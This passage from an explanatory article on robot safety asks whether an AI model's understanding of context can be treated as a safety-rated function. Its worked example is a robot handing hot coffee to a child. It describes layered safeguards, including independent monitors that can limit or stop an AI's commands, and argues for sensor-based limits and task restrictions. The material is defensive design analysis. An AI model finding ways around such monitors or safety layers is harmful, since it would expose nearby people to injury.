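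Besides rare failures, a testable safety property needs a precise definition, a repeatable measurement and a threshold tied to harm. Only part of context understanding is precisely defined. "Do not lift more than 20 kg" is precise, but whether a situation calls for recovery or for human help is a judgement, and the experts' majority vote differed from the reference answer in 6% to 8% of cases. The measurement is fairly repeatable. Anyone can run the same items again, and when Cui and colleagues rescored five models with a different AI grader, the results changed by at most 1.5 points. There is no threshold, because nobody has worked out what score would keep injuries below an acceptable level.

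### A layer above the controller, or part of it

One way to use such an imperfect model is to place it above a conventional safety controller and let it add caution but never remove any, as with the heart-rate rule described earlier. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* proposes several safeguards of this kind: training shapes the model's behaviour, a second check screens each action before the robot commits to it, and an independent monitor can limit or stop commands as they reach the robot. *LEASH* also proposes a safety layer that developers can add to nearly any AI-driven robot.

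Backing up a reasoning model with a lower safety layer works well when both layers can detect the same hazard. If the model fails to detect a person, for example, a laser scanner in the lower layer still stops the arm.

In the coffee example, the lower layer's scanner detects the child and its controller limits the arm's speed and force, but neither can prevent the robot from handing over the cup. The whole system therefore fails as often as the model does. If only one part of the control system prevents an injury, that part is performing a safety function, even if its designers don't call it one. This is the argument for requiring context understanding to become safety-rated too.

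The logic is sound, but no one knows how to meet the requirement. The results of millions of hours of testing would apply only to the version tested, and Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 just over three months after Gemini Robotics 2. A second copy of the model would probably make the same mistake about the cup.

Engineers can often avoid the problem by defining the hazard as something a simple sensor can measure. For example, a temperature sensor in the gripper could prevent the robot from offering anyone a cup hotter than 50°C. This is cruder than real understanding, since adults would get lukewarm coffee too, but an engineer can test the sensor and calculate how often it will fail. A sheath that covers a blade whenever the arm moves near people would work the same way.

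Restricting a robot's tasks can achieve more than testing its AI. If a site's rules allow the robot to carry only closed, cool containers, it will not be holding hot coffee when a child walks up. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, describes ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour but does not certify the whole system or decide what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

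Some hazards will be unforeseen, and for these the model's judgement is better than nothing. Benchmark scores are a reasonable way to choose a model for handling them. But a plant should assess the risk of each task as if the model were absent, and if that risk is unacceptable, the robot should not do the task near people. This restricts general-purpose robots most, because their main attraction is that they can do tasks nobody planned for.
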